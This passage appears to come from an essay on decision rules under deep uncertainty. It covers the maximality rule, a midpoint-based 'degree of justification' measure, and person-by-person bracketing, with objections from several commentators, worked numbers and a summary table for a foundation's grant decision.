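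Clifton mainly worried that being best on one distribution gives an option very little support. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one distribution and terrible on another, where the right choice is to leave and campaign for a pause. Clifton didn't want such a weak reason to override other moral views. Clifton also found the coin toss odd, because whichever way the coin lands, the person no longer prefers the resulting gamble to the option they rejected. Thornley replied that the rule never requires anyone to toss a coin, because the lottery is only meant to show what is wrong with the rejected option.

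Vinding shared second place, having entered under a pseudonym because he had dealt with all three judges before. He illustrates his objection to the maximality rule with an action that would at best save a group of people from lifelong torture and at worst add a nanosecond of torture. The rule can't rank it above doing nothing. To put his idea of degrees into numbers, he offers a simple measure of how far an option beats doing nothing when its range includes zero:

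degree = midpoint of the range / half its width

A degree of 1 means fully better and −1 means fully worse. The torture case scores almost 1. The foundation's range of −70 to +110 has a midpoint of 20 and a half-width of 90, so expanding scores 20/90, or 0.22. If the remote effect could be ten times as large in either direction, the score would fall to 0.02. On this measure, greater doubt about the future weakens the case for a near-term benefit but never removes it entirely.

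Vinding compares two options by subtracting one option's midpoint from the other's and dividing by the sum of their half-widths. Clifton objected that something that happens under either option could then reverse the ranking. The table uses an example from Vinding's reply, with values under the four most extreme distributions.

| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Midpoint of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
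| A | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Event that happens either way | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A plus the event | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B plus the event | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Including the event in the calculation reverses the ranking, putting B ahead of A. Vinding thinks this may be reasonable, because the event changes the range of total outcomes each option could lead to. He adds that midpoints are only one way to measure degrees. The objection still seems serious for the midpoint measure, since a board would have to decide how much of the rest of the world to include before comparing two grants.

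DiGiovanni worried instead that the ends of the range are too vague. If someone can defend −150 for the remote effect as easily as −90, the foundation's range becomes −130 to +110 and its score falls from 0.22 to −0.08. Vinding accepts that scores near zero are inconclusive. He suggests comparing the plans that look best with those that look worst, where the gap may be large enough that the vagueness doesn't change which is better. In practice he favours research and flexible resources, with bets on particular interventions in proportion to the strength of the evidence for them.

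The other second-prize winner, writing as Impartial Partially, defended a version of bracketing that Clifton and colleagues had rejected. Under this version, the board would ask which option is better for each person separately, set aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and add up the rest. Impartial Partially argues that altruism is concern for individual people, so if one person has a clear complaint against an option and nobody else has a clear complaint either way, a judgment about a larger total shouldn't override that complaint.

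This example shows why Clifton and his colleagues preferred to start from groups of people rather than individuals. Suppose an action gives Ann 1 unit, takes 15 units from either Ben or Cara, and gives the other one 5, and nobody has any idea which of the two would lose. Only Ann is clearly better or worse off, so the person-by-person method favours the action, even though the three are certain to lose 9 units between them. Clifton's preferred version adds up the effects on all three and rejects the action.

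One reader raised a case in which an action provides a tasty snack today, leaves broken glass that will probably injure somebody in a hundred years, and has some large effect on the distant future that could be good or bad. The injured person might gain or lose more from the distant effect than from the glass, so the method leaves them out of the calculation and favors the action because of the snack. Impartial Partially replied that moral rules against injuring people forbid the action anyway, and was open to counting moments of people's lives instead of whole lives, so that the injury would count separately. But counting moments doesn't settle how to treat people who may never exist, and Mogensen thought the method's verdicts might depend on how one identifies those people.

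The essay made DiGiovanni more inclined to accept the person-by-person version, but no more confident that it would often give an answer. A malaria charity seems good for some future people and bad for others, and whether the good outweighs the bad is as unclear as before.

### Six answers for the foundation

The table shows what the board would do about the expansion under each response. One column uses the study's actual finding of 20 units of near-term good per $1 million, and the other assumes the study had found 20 units of near-term harm instead. Both columns use the staff's best guess of +10 for the remote effect. The bracketing row assumes that no other group has a clear stake in the choice.

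| Response | Near-term effect of +20 | Near-term effect of −20 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the best guess | Expand, for an expected +30 | Keep the money, since expanding is worth −10 |
| Choose on other grounds | Keep existing promises; either choice about expansion is acceptable | Keep the money, if knowingly making people less safe is wrong in itself |
| Bracketing | Expand | Keep the money |
| Capacity-building | Save most of the money, train testers and pay for research | The same, but train the testers for other work |
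| Choose an option that is best on some distribution | Expand fully or not at all | Expand fully or not at all |
| Degrees of justification | Expand a little (0.22) and pay for research | Don't expand (−0.22), and pay for research |
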